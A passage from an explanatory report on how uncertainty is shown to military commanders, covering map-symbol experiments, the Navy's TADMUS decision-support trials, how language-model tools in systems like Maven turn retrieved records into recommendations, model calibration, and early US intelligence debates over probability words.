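That can be the right choice. Suppose a player loses 100 points if a missile gets through and 30 for shooting down a plane. Ignoring the value of waiting, the player should fire whenever $100p > 30(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a missile, so whenever $p$ is above about 23%. These values are invented, and a real ship would need different ones. The finding still matters for the decision whether to wait, because drawing the uncertainty can change the point at which people fire. Whether that change is an improvement depends on how harmful each mistake is.

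None of these methods corrects an inaccurate probability. If the software sets an icon's transparency from the truck's raw score of 0.91, the launcher icon will look nearly solid. But on a road where launchers make up 2% of traffic, the chance that the truck is a launcher is about 17%, so the icon should be faint. Adding a percentage would not necessarily make the reader more cautious either. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* describes mixed results for numerical confidence, including one study in which showing it had little effect on how much people relied on a model whose overall accuracy they already knew.

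### Clutter and hard edges

Every ellipse, blur and number takes up space or attention that other symbols need. On a screen with 60 tracks, 60 growing ellipses would overlap until nobody could tell which ellipse belonged to which track. Kirschenbaum and colleagues tested only one contact and acknowledge that this problem arises in crowded coastal waters.

Matthews and colleagues describe Canadian experiments that measured the drawbacks of showing uncertainty on map symbols. The researchers displayed three levels of data quality for each track, using a partly filled bar beside the symbol, a ring of varying size around it, or the strength of the symbol's colour. Participants counted symbols of one type in one task, and in another they found a symbol and rated the quality of its data.

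Participants interpreted colour strength most consistently, but it made the symbols slower and harder to find. The bar interfered least with finding symbols, but people did not always agree on what a given fill level meant. Participants did badly at both tasks with the rings. Varying the colour strength of the bar or ring did not help. The researchers preferred a small separate mark such as the bar, which operators could switch off when the screen became crowded.

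Fading a symbol to show uncertainty also makes it easier to overlook. *On Varying the Detectability of Symbols to Encode Data Uncertainty* points out that earlier researchers who changed a symbol's size or brightness for this purpose had also changed how easily a viewer would notice it. This could be dangerous in a targeting display, because an uncertain contact may be the one that most needs a second look.

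Ratings of how natural a display feels do not show whether it interferes with other tasks. MacEachren, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *Visual Semiotics & Uncertainty Visualization*, studied which visual codes people find intuitive for uncertainty about space, time and other attributes. According to *Where Are You?*, a paper on judging locations in GPS-like displays, fuzziness and graded point size did best. That paper also points out that such work assumes a code that feels uncertain will help people reason about uncertainty. The Canadian experiments give reason to doubt this assumption, because the code that people understood most consistently was also the one that interfered with their other task.

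The Canadian researchers also concluded that separate marks for doubt about position, lateness, type of platform and identity would be unworkable, and recommended one mark for overall quality. A single mark keeps the map readable but doesn't show what is in doubt. A half-filled bar beside the truck could mean that the staff are unsure where it is, in which case another sighting would help, or unsure what it is, in which case they may need a different sensor.

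A 95% ellipse has a sharp edge, but the probability does not drop suddenly there, and one object in 20 lies outside the ellipse even if the model is perfect. A planner who treats the line as a boundary may clear civilians only from the area inside it. Some viewers also mistake the size of the ellipse for the size of the object. Designers can soften the edge with shading or draw two nested ellipses, but both add clutter.

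### Users prefer realistic displays that serve them worse

Users' preferences can be a poor guide to choosing military graphics, and many users would prefer something more lifelike than a diamond with an ellipse. *Naive Realism* (Smallman and St. John, 2005) reviews a series of studies for the US Navy in which users liked miniature three-dimensional ships and aircraft better than abstract military symbols and expected them to improve performance. In tests of naming, memory and visual search, however, they identified objects better with the symbols.

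Part of the reason is that real aircraft look alike, while designers made the symbols distinct. A perspective view also makes it hard to separate heading from changes in altitude. In one of the article's examples, two aircraft icons seem to be heading the same way, although one is flying level to the south-east and the other is descending to the east. Hines wanted three-dimensional displays so that radar operators would no longer have to memorise altitudes, but the Navy studies found perspective views surprisingly poor for judging exact relative positions and distances.

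Users who looked away from a busy screen often missed what had changed. One tool automatically listed important changes in a table, which improved response times by up to 80% and reduced missed changes to zero. Another let users replay recent events at high speed. Many participants and fellow researchers predicted that replay would be useful, but people did worse with it than with no tool because they missed new changes while watching old ones.

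Smallman and St. John were mostly reviewing their own experiments in support of their own theory. A later article, *Naïve Realism* (2011), also reports that added realism often impairs performance. Their evidence counts against choosing a display by asking people which one they like, and there is no obvious reason to trust a preference for prose more than a preference for realistic aircraft icons. It does not count against ellipses, which are highly abstract.

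### Doubts with no place on the map

Some doubts about evidence are spatial. If the signal attributed to the truck could have come from anywhere within ten kilometres, a designer can draw that area as a circle, and the reader will see at once how many other vehicles are inside it, whereas a written description would have to list them.

A designer can put a question mark beside a symbol when its source is doubtful, but the mark does not show what is wrong with the report or what would resolve the doubt. The informant may have lied about a truck, for example, or repeated a rumour that two other informants also heard.

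Intentions are even harder to show on a map. DST Group's *Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support* (2016), an Australian defence report, lists an adversary's intent, capabilities and location among the things commanders don't know precisely when they plan. Of these, only location fits naturally on a map. The *Vincennes* had accurate data on where Flight 655 was, so a correctly drawn uncertainty ellipse around it would have been tiny. The captain needed to know who was flying the aircraft and why it was coming towards him.

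A map also can't easily show that one uncertainty depends on another. Suppose a vehicle is almost certainly a launcher if a detected signal came from it, and probably a lorry if the signal came from elsewhere. A blended icon shows both possibilities as one intermediate shade, just as it would if the staff had only a blurry photograph. The icon omits the most useful fact, that tracing the signal would nearly settle the question, which a single written sentence can explain.

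## The Navy experiment with graphical track displays and evidence lists

A map has little room to show uncertainty about what an aircraft is or why it is approaching, so in the 1990s the US Navy tried putting that information beside the map, partly in graphs and partly in a list of the evidence for and against each assessment. The work was part of a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which the Navy started after two opposite mistakes. The captain of the *Vincennes* had fired on an airliner, and the captain of the frigate *Stark* had held his fire against an Iraqi jet, which then hit his ship with two missiles. A display that only made captains more reluctant to fire might have prevented the first mistake but would have made the second more likely.

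### How officers recognised threats

The designers began with a study of how officers made such judgments at sea. *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* (Kaempf, Miller and Wolf, 1993) reports interviews with 31 experienced people from ships with the Aegis combat system. The interviews yielded accounts of 14 real incidents. Of the 183 decisions in those incidents, 103 were assessments of the situation, and most of the rest were choices of what to do.

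The officers assessed situations in two ways. In *feature matching*, an officer compares an aircraft with patterns he remembers. For example, a large aircraft that climbs steadily along a civil air route looks like an airliner. When no familiar pattern fits, the officer uses *story building*, constructing an explanation that covers the facts. Hutchins and colleagues point out that a low-flying aircraft that slows down may be collecting better targeting data. It could also be slowing down for harmless reasons.

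Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that feature matching accounted for 87% of the assessments and story building for 12%. Kaempf and colleagues found no third method, so the 12% should probably be 13%. When officers chose an action, they nearly always took the one that the situation brought to mind, and compared several options in only 5% of cases.

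These percentages depend on officers' memories of 14 incidents, and they weight every assessment equally. Most aircraft near a warship are easy to classify. The few that a crew must build a story to explain may well be the ones it shoots down by mistake, so a designer shouldn't give story building only an eighth of the design effort.

In the programme's early simulations, experienced teams confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first assessment of a track after new information had contradicted it. Most of the recorded errors, though, were omissions, such as failing to take a defensive measure in time.

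### Inside the prototype

The designers wanted to leave decisions to the officers, so the prototype did not filter the data. In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison distinguish *status displays*, which show what is known about the situation, from *command displays*, which give an instruction without reasons. They preferred status displays because an officer who receives only an instruction must work out the reasons for it before he can responsibly fire. A written recommendation falls between the two, since it gives reasons but only the ones the software selected.

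The **track profile** was a graph of one aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship. A line showed where the aircraft had been, and shaded areas showed where it could fire on the ship and where the ship could fire on it. The airliner that approached the *Vincennes* would have appeared as a steadily rising line, so nobody would have needed to remember its earlier altitudes.

The **response manager** was next to it and used the same distance scale. Each planned action, such as sending a warning or readying the ship's defences, had a horizontal bar covering the distances at which it would be useful. A pointer moved along the scale with the aircraft, and colours marked the actions the crew had already taken. This module came closest to a command display, but the pointer also showed the reason for each action, which was that the aircraft was now at the right distance for it.

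The track summary gave a track's current bearing, range, course, speed and altitude in labelled rows, along with the software's assessment of it as a threat or a non-threat. A priority list ranked the tracks that needed attention and showed the latest alert for each.

**Basis for assessment** was the module for story building. For each hypothesis, such as "threat" or "non-threat", it listed the supporting evidence, the contrary evidence and the assumptions an officer would have to accept. The second version also listed what was unknown. An officer could switch to another hypothesis and see how the same data fitted it. For example, an officer might have to assume that an aircraft was carrying a weapon to call it a threat, and could then send a friendly aircraft to check.

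The designers hoped that this layout would stop officers from settling on an early explanation and ignoring whatever didn't fit. The idea seems to come from an earlier window called SABER, which also set out hypotheses with their evidence and assumptions. In *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*, Rummel (1995) showed SABER and six other proposed windows to experienced officers. He sorted the officers into "analysts", "validaters" and "reluctant users", and one officer's preferred layout left SABER out.

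In this format, the invented truck from earlier would look roughly like this:

| Hypothesis: the truck is a launcher | |
|---|---|
| Evidence for | Detector score of 0.91; one signals report |
| Evidence against | One image |
| Unknown | Whether the signal came from this truck; where the truck is now |
| Assumptions | Camouflage or a poor angle explains the image |

The written recommendation used camouflage to dismiss the contradicting image, whereas the evidence list presents it as an assumption, which encourages someone to check it. But the software can only sort evidence this way if a designer has already decided what each item implies. Hutchins and colleagues explain that the model has a fixed set of conclusions and that each item of data maps directly to one of them. An altitude of 15,000 feet does not fit this scheme well, because it suits both airliners and attackers.

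The last module, **comparison to norms**, had a row of coloured squares for eight readings on the selected track. The colours showed whether each reading fitted the typical values for a threat, did not fit them, or was unknown. Moving the cursor over a square showed the details in words, for example that a radar emission belonged to a type of fighter that carries Exocet missiles.

### Eight teams and four scenarios

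Morrison and colleagues tested the first version of the prototype in a simulator in San Diego with eight expert Navy teams. They focused on each team's commanding officer and tactical action officer, who directs the ship's fighting on the captain's behalf. Every team played four scenarios, two with its usual displays and two with the prototype added, for 32 runs in all. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition, and trained the officers on both sets of displays beforehand.

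The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with a great many aircraft and ships to deal with in a short time. Many of the tracks were highly ambiguous. The main results were these:

| Measure | Effect of adding the prototype |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts identified early in the scenario | More |
| Critical contacts identified midway | More |
| Critical contacts identified late | No difference |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | More |
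| Warnings sent and aircraft illuminated with radar | No difference |

The researchers measured the first three by stopping at set times to ask each team which tracks mattered most, then comparing the answers with those of five independent experts. The early and midway differences were statistically significant. The dangerous tracks may have become obvious on any display by the end, but a captain who recognises one early has more ways to respond.

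A separate group of experts used the rules of engagement to score the teams' actions. Teams with the prototype were significantly more likely to take defensive action in time. The researchers had also predicted that these teams would delay provocative actions, but the number of warnings and radar illuminations did not change. Several experts argued that these counts might be a poor measure, because a commander who understood the situation might reasonably decide not to provoke a pilot. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact and is compatible with almost any number of warnings.

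A bigger problem is that the positive results all concern dangerous tracks. Morrison and colleagues do not report how often teams prepared to fire on a harmless aircraft or wrongly labeled one critical. A display that made officers more suspicious of every track could have improved the same scores. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the prototype helped teams notice threats sooner, but much weaker evidence that it helped them tell threats from harmless aircraft.

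### Fewer questions about the data

The researchers also recorded and classified what the teams said to each other. Teams talked less when they used the prototype, mainly because they exchanged less basic sensor data. Who talked to whom stayed the same. About 40% of messages passed between the two senior officers, and another 35% passed between the tactical action officer and the rest of the team.

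Hutchins and colleagues describe one case in which a commanding officer heard his tactical action officer order a warning, looked at the track's history on the screen, and could see the reason for the order without asking.

About a fifth of all messages were clarifications, in which someone asked about or corrected earlier information. Questions about speed and altitude, radar and radio emissions, and the overall tactical picture were less common with the prototype. Questions about where a track was on the map stayed as common as before, probably because the prototype was not linked to the map. Clarifications of ambiguous orders became slightly, but not significantly, more common, perhaps because officers had started referring to tracks more precisely and expected others to do the same.

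The paper's abstract reports significantly fewer messages to clarify the tactical situation, but the detailed results show no difference in clarifications overall. The reduction seems to have been limited to certain topics.

The statistical evidence is also a little weaker than it looks. For the drop in sensor-data messages, the researchers report a *t* value of 2.16 with 15 degrees of freedom, which implies 16 pairs of measurements. But there were only eight teams, and two measurements from the same team are not independent. With eight pairs, the same *t* value would give a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the drop may be real but is not firmly established.

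### What the officers used and what they liked

Observers noted once a minute whether each officer was attending to the prototype. Officers attended to it 66% of the time. Commanding officers used it somewhat more than tactical action officers, especially to follow a track's behaviour and check which responses were still pending. Tactical action officers looked more often for numbers and sensor data. Both groups spent most of their time with the prototype on the track summary, track profile and response manager.

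The officers rated the prototype's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7 and its ease of use at 4.16 out of 5. They found the modules they could read at a glance easiest to use and rated the mostly text ones lower, particularly the list of alerts. But they considered the evidence list important, and reported that it helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to read it.

The textual modules, which received the lower ratings, contained lists. A list of alerts that grows during a fight may be tiresome for reasons that don't apply to a short explanation, so the ratings aren't evidence against words in general. They do suggest that officers wanted text to help them resolve a doubtful case rather than keep track of 20 aircraft.

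Officers also rated the evidence list highly as a way to avoid attacking friendly or neutral aircraft. Morrison and colleagues write that the module reduces the likelihood of such mistakes, but they did not measure this. In their abstract, they also credit the prototype with greater confidence and lower workload, although their results include no measure of either.

Officers disliked the coloured squares and did not use them as the designers had intended, so the second version left them out. This is surprising, because the squares directly supported feature matching, the method used in 87% of assessments. The track profile also supported feature matching, and officers liked it. Perhaps officers recognise an aircraft by what it does over time, which a row of separate judgements on its speed, altitude and emissions does not show.

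The unpopular module may still have contributed to one of the clearest benefits. Its coloured squares led to written details about each track's radar and radio emissions, and clarifications about emissions showed the clearest drop. Hutchins and colleagues report that officers liked having these details without having to ask another operator, so they apparently wanted the written details but not the squares that led to them.

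### Limits of the comparison

Eight teams is a small sample, though recruiting more is hard when each needs an experienced captain. Testing every team in both conditions helped, because differences in skill between teams largely cancel out.

A more serious limit is that the prototype was added to the existing displays. Teams that had it saw more information as well as better-arranged information, and the experiment cannot separate these effects. The researchers also lacked the resources to test each module separately. The track profile alone might have produced all the gains, or the evidence list might have produced most of them despite the limited time officers spent on it.

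The results support adding graphs and evidence lists to the displays of the 1990s. They don't show that either is better than a good written summary of the same track, because no team received one. The officers' usual displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing, so a sentence with that information might also have helped them.

### The second version and later tests

The second version had its own map, linked to the other modules, on a pair of touch screens. It added an arrow showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. It also gave the age of each alert instead of the time it occurred, so officers no longer had to calculate it. For the invented truck, the display would read "last seen 47 minutes ago" instead of "last seen 14:13".

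Schmorrow (1998), in *A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, tested this version by giving people tasks such as finding a track by its number and working out whether an aircraft was close enough to fire. The system missed his targets for ease of use and 90% successful completion, but met his target for satisfaction. Every participant reported enjoying it and expected it to be a significant step forward.

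A larger team study would not have isolated the display's effect either. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999) describes a plan to compare eight six-person teams on ordinary displays with eight that had both the prototype and special training in decision-making and teamwork. If the second group did better, the training might be the reason. Five earlier teams had used the prototype without the training, but mainly to help the researchers refine their procedure. The paper reports plans and progress rather than results.

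In a later study, *The Impact of a Response Management Tool on Air Warfare*, St. John (1998) tested the response manager alone. He showed 16 Navy officers printed snapshots of eight aircraft, each for up to 15 seconds, and asked what they would order. One version of the response manager always listed the full set of actions. Another listed only those that suited the aircraft's presumed type, so for an apparent airliner it listed five mild defensive options. A third listed the full set but used colour to mark the suitable actions. St. John told the officers that the lists were only suggestions and that they could order anything else or nothing.

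Even so, the officers tended to choose from the list they were shown. Their orders differed significantly between versions of the list for presumed commercial aircraft but not for presumed enemies, though St. John had found an effect for both types in an earlier experiment. Officers who had served as captains or tactical action officers were influenced just as much as the others. The colour-coded version produced orders much like those from the full list, so leaving options out had a stronger effect than marking some as suitable.

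The short list steered officers away from aggressive actions, which would help if the aircraft really was an airliner but could delay a response the ship needed if the software had mistaken an attacker for one.

St. John also asked the officers to rate how threatening each aircraft was. The list of options affected what the officers ordered but not these ratings. A written recommendation usually proposes only one action, fewer than any list in this experiment. It might therefore change a commander's decision without changing his understanding of the situation, and a test of that understanding would miss the effect.

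## How a chat interface produces a written recommendation

In a chat interface, a language model writes the options when someone asks for them, whereas in St. John's experiment a designer had decided in advance which actions each officer would see. The model's options depend heavily on which records the software finds and how it turns them into text.

### The 2023 demonstrations

Palantir, the data company that builds Maven Smart System, released a video in 2023 of its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which runs language models on a customer's private network. In the video, according to Vice's *Palantir Demos AI to Fight Wars*, an operator responsible for eastern Europe receives an alert that an enemy is massing equipment near friendly forces. He asks a ChatGPT-style chatbot for more details, then asks it to guess which enemy units might be involved.

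*A Military Chatbot Can Create Battle Plans* describes an operator using a chatbot after an object-detection model finds a tank in satellite imagery. The operator tells the chatbot to send a drone, and the drone's video confirms the detection. He then asks the chatbot for three courses of action, and its suggestions include sending a fighter jet.

The scenario was fictional, and CSIS calls the workflow "notional", an illustration of features Palantir was planning. The largest language model involved had 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which was small even then. The video is therefore weak evidence of the quality of today's recommendations, but it shows the intended format.

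Scale AI, best known for preparing training data, demonstrated a similar assistant called Donovan. *Integrated AI*, an article on a commentator's website, describes an operator asking it to find ships behaving unusually in the Taiwan Strait. For a scenario about radar jamming, Donovan also produced three courses of action, including a patrol aircraft flyby and the use of underwater assets. The article mentions in passing that Donovan is deployed in US defence environments, which is weak evidence and doesn't establish that anyone has used this function in an operation.

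When a user asks for three courses of action, a chat interface usually gives three, even when the evidence supports only one or none. If the user asks for three ways to attack, the list may not include "wait for another image". The officers in St. John's study tended to choose from the list in front of them, so this omission could matter more than the wording of any option.

### What Maven contains

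Maven's own language-model tools run on classified networks, so less is public about them. CSIS lists three from unpublished Palantir documents:

- Maven Threads lets users analyse documents that they upload.
- Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants with access to an organisation's own information and tools.
- Maven Logic lets users build, test and release functions that call a language model, without writing code.

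Maven Logic makes the system harder to evaluate as a whole, because two headquarters could build different functions and get recommendations of different quality from the same software.

The documents show that these tools exist, but not how often anyone asks them whether to strike something. Two examples that Palantir published in March 2026 come closer to showing that use. In one, Maven took in detections from an outside AI system and let users question an assistant about them. In the other, an assistant received detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps.

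Reports of wartime use come from unnamed people. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a republished BBC report, says that staff organised satellite and drone imagery in Maven and the data then went to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. Someone who had seen a Palantir demonstration said officials also frequently used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors.

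| Function | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Guessing the enemy unit and proposing three attacks (AIP) | Company demonstration of a fictional scenario |
| Proposing three courses of action (Donovan) | Company demonstration; a commentator says the product is deployed |
| Threads, Agent Studio and Logic | Company documents on Maven |
| Recommending next steps from drone detections | Company example from 2026 |
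| Identifying potential targets; writing one-page briefs | Unnamed sources describing actual use |

In these accounts, chat supplements the map. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, describes Claude as sitting "on top" of existing software, more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent, with no connection to weapons. Maven is still a map-based interface, so an operator who doubts a paragraph can look at the symbols and imagery beside it, but a superior who receives only the one-page brief cannot.

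### The change of model supplier

Until 2026, the language model in Maven was Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon wanted a contract allowing any lawful use, and Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month deadline for phasing Claude out.

The Marine Corps told Janes in March that it would not use Claude in Maven (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). Other users took longer to stop, partly because Palantir had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude and would have to rebuild parts of the software, according to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the migration was nearly over. The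 Pentagon then announced that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", but people cited by MyJoyOnline said staff had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, gave the fullest public account of the models that replaced Anthropic's on 11 October. He said the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which customers can run on their own computers (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Users who build applications choose the model. This is a supplier's description of the Pentagon as a whole, so it does not identify which model writes the recommendations on any particular Maven screen, and the model may vary between applications.

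The change looks settled for now. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that on 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. In October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, but Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* describes the designation as still in force in November. Palantir continues to work with Anthropic, according to Constantin's *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic* (2026).

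A new model can change the recommendations even if the screen looks the same. Kahn worries that the risk of automation bias will be slightly higher at first, because staff will watch for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones.

Staff may have trusted Maven too much even before the change. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI before the strike on the Iranian girls' school. Sankar disputes this. The allegation concerns Maven's AI in general, so it does not show that anyone acted on a written recommendation.

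### From the question to the retrieved records

The public accounts of Maven do not describe how its assistants work internally. Most systems that answer questions from an organisation's records use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software finds relevant records, puts them into the model's input as text, and has the model write an answer from them. Suppose such a system holds these invented records about the truck, and the time is now 15:00:

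| Record | Time | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 14:13 | Launcher 0.91, covered lorry 0.06, crane lorry 0.03 |
| Track | 14:13 | Estimated position and its covariance matrix |
| Signals report | 13:50 | Radio of a type that launchers carry, somewhere within 10 km |
| Image note | 14:05 | "Flatbed with crane arm, partly under tarpaulin" |

An officer types, "Should we strike the launcher near the bridge?" The question assumes that the truck near the bridge is a launcher. A good model might challenge that assumption. The question "What is the truck near the bridge?" would have left the truck's identity open. The software also adds instructions from the application's developer, which the officer may never see. If these require the model to recommend one action in under 100 words, it has little room to express doubt.

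Next, the software looks for records. One common method converts the question and every record into long lists of numbers, called vectors, that represent their meaning. It then measures how closely each record's vector $\mathbf{d}$ points in the same direction as the question's vector $\mathbf{q}$:

$$\text{similarity}(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d}) = \frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert}$$

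The software keeps a fixed number of the most similar records. Suppose the detection scores 0.82, the signals report 0.77, the track 0.74 and the image note 0.58. All four reach the model if the software keeps four records, but if it keeps three, the image note drops out, partly because it doesn't mention a launcher. The model would then write a paragraph with no contradicting evidence, and the officer could not tell from the wording that any existed.

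Similarity also depends little on a report's age or reliability. A month-old report about launchers near the bridge could rank above this morning's report about a truck. If two messages repeat the same intercepted signal, the software may retrieve both, and they can look like two sources.

A database query avoids some of these problems because it can fetch every record linked to the truck's track. But it misses any report that nobody has linked to the track, and a filter such as "scores above 0.8" removes the detections that are most in doubt.

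### From fields to sentences

Language models take text as input, so the software has to convert the fields it has retrieved. A simple template might turn the detection into this:

> Mobile launcher detected at 14:13, high confidence (0.91).

The template has reduced three candidates to one and turned an unchecked score into "high confidence". If a shorter template left out the score or the time, the model could only omit that value or make one up.

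Including the time of the sighting doesn't guarantee that the model will treat the sighting as old. A language model has no clock, so it can't work out that 47 minutes have passed unless the software also supplies the current time. It would be safer for the software to calculate the elapsed time itself.

The record for a map track loses even more information when it is turned into text. A covariance matrix is hard to put into words, so a designer will probably give the model only the coordinates, which make the position look exact. With one more line in the template, the software could instead calculate how much the uncertainty has grown and give the model a sentence such as "The truck is probably within 14 km of this point".

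Similarly, a summary of the signals report might replace "somewhere within 10 km" with "from the same area", the phrase used in the invented recommendation earlier. This wording makes the link between the signal and the truck sound much closer than it is.

### From records to a recommendation

The model writes its answer one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the input and everything it has written so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

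$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the input, including the retrieved records, and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$. Each token depends on the earlier ones, so the order of the sentences affects what the model writes. The invented recommendation opens by saying that the truck is very likely a launcher and that the commander should approve a strike. Every later sentence follows from that opening, and text that has already stated a conclusion usually goes on to give reasons for it.

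When the model gets to the image, it has to fit a crane arm into an argument for a strike. A natural way to do this is to write, "Camouflage or a poor viewing angle could explain the difference." The model can add "independently" to its description of the signals report for the same reason. The recommendation then presents two conflicting reports as a single account with a small complication.

Many recent models write out some reasoning before they make a recommendation, so they can compare the reports first. This should help, but the reader often sees only the final paragraph or a summary of the reasoning. The model also cannot consider a record that the software never retrieved.

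Finally, the paragraph appears beside the map and starts to go out of date. The map may update the truck's symbol every few seconds, but the text stays as it was at 15:00. If the commander reads "47 minutes ago" at 15:12, the sighting is 59 minutes old. Using the speed error assumed earlier, the radius of the 95% area has grown from 13.8 km to about 17.3 km. Copying the paragraph into a brief adds to the delay and leaves out the map, which might have shown that the text was out of date.

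### Why weak evidence can still read smoothly

Suppose the model has written "The truck is a" and assigns a probability of 55% to "launcher" and 45% to "lorry" as the next word. In another case, with much stronger evidence, it assigns 99% to "launcher". If it writes "launcher" both times, the two sentences are identical, and ordinary chat software does not display the probabilities that differed. The surrounding words are easy to predict in both cases because they depend far more on grammar and the usual style of military reports than on what the truck is.

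Models also often express doubt in words, but a hedge is generated text too, and it appears only if the model's training and instructions make it likely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that common tests discourage hedging. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score. The paper proposes deducting points for errors. If a wrong answer loses nine points, a model with probability $p$ of being right should answer only when $p - 9(1-p) > 0$, or when $p$ is above 90%.

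Staff officers can also write confidently about things they do not know, but a commander can ask an officer what he saw. A model asked a follow-up question may just generate more text from the same records.

### Getting a confidence figure from the model

A designer could print the model's confidence as a number beside the paragraph. This number can come from token probabilities. The software asks the model, "Is the truck a launcher? Answer yes or no," and reads the probabilities of the two answers. If "yes" has a probability of 0.72 and "no" has 0.08, with the rest spread over other words, the confidence in "yes" is $0.72/(0.72+0.08) = 0.90$.

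Token probabilities can show how confident the model is only when the answer is short. In a paragraph of 120 tokens that each had a probability of 0.95, the probability of the whole paragraph would be $0.95^{120}$, or about 0.2%. That figure is low because a paragraph can be worded in many ways, so it is almost no help in judging whether the truck is a launcher. Even a short answer can mislead if the model reasons first. If it has already written "so this is a launcher", the probability of "yes" will be close to 1 however doubtful the reasoning was.

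The change of supplier affects this method because anyone running an open-weight model such as Nemotron can read all its token probabilities, while a company that sells access to a closed model may not provide them. Training also affects the method. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after its initial training, but less so after the further training that made it a better assistant.

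A designer can also ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. If the model outputs "launcher" in 17 of 20 runs, the agreement is 85%. With so few runs the standard error is $\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15/20}$, about 8 percentage points, so another 20 runs could easily give 75% or 95%. More runs would narrow this range but take more computing. They would not correct a retrieval error. If the software left out the image note, the note is missing from every run, and all 20 runs may still give the same answer.

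The easiest method is to ask the model how confident it is. But its input includes the detector's 0.91, so it may repeat something close to that. On the road where launchers make up 2% of traffic, the correct figure is about 17%. A model could calculate this if it had the base rate and the detector's test results, but ordinary software could do so more reliably with the same data.

Each of these figures describes confidence in a particular answer, so the screen has to show which answer. "85%" beside the truck paragraph could refer to the truck's identity, its position or the advice to strike. The advice also depends on how much harm a mistake would cause, so it can't prove true or false in the same way as the truck's identity or position.

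Recent studies of calibration give mixed results. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked models very hard academic questions and had them state their confidence. The models got most of the questions wrong while stating high confidence, and their calibration errors exceeded 70 percentage points. However, the researchers had selected questions that earlier models failed, so the test probably exaggerates models' overconfidence on ordinary questions.

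*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six models that reason before answering with similar models that do not, using six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence matched their accuracy more closely, in 33 of 36 comparisons. This is encouraging for newer systems, but a model can be better calibrated than another and still give confidence figures that are not accurate enough for a strike decision.

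Training can also target calibration directly. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had models state a confidence $c$ and added a penalty of $(c-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the average penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2$$

which is lowest when $c = p$, so exaggerating doesn't pay. Models trained this way became better calibrated without losing accuracy, while training that rewarded only correct answers made calibration worse.

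None of these studies used conflicting sensor reports about a vehicle, and developers have since replaced many of the models. A military buyer would need to test the complete system, including its retrieval settings and templates, on cases with known answers. With 100 recommendations that each claimed 90% confidence, the margin of error on the true success rate would be about 6 percentage points. The buyer would have to repeat the test whenever the model changed. Past operations would supply only some of the cases, because it is often hard to establish what a destroyed truck was, and nobody may ever learn what a truck was if the commander decided not to strike it.

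## Probability words and numbers in intelligence and model-written advice

Even if a buyer has tested a system and trusts its confidence figure, the designer must choose how to show that figure to the commander. The display could use a number, such as 85%, or a *verbal probability*, a word or phrase such as "very likely" that expresses a likelihood. US intelligence agencies have argued about this choice since the early 1950s and have mostly used words.

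### Kent and the "serious possibility"

In March 1951 US intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls that a State Department planner asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent, who had helped approve it, said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the planner, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording with him, and their estimates ranged from 20% to 80%. They could all accept the phrase because each of them could read their own estimate into it.

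Kent and a colleague tried to fix this with a table. Their first attempt gave each of 11 phrases its own odds, which they soon judged too fine for the evidence they had. The second started from the numbers and had only five ranges, with "probable" meaning 75%, give or take 12 points. These ranges had gaps between them. "Almost certainly not" ended at 12% and "probably not" started at 20%, so no phrase covered the invented truck's 17% chance of being a launcher.

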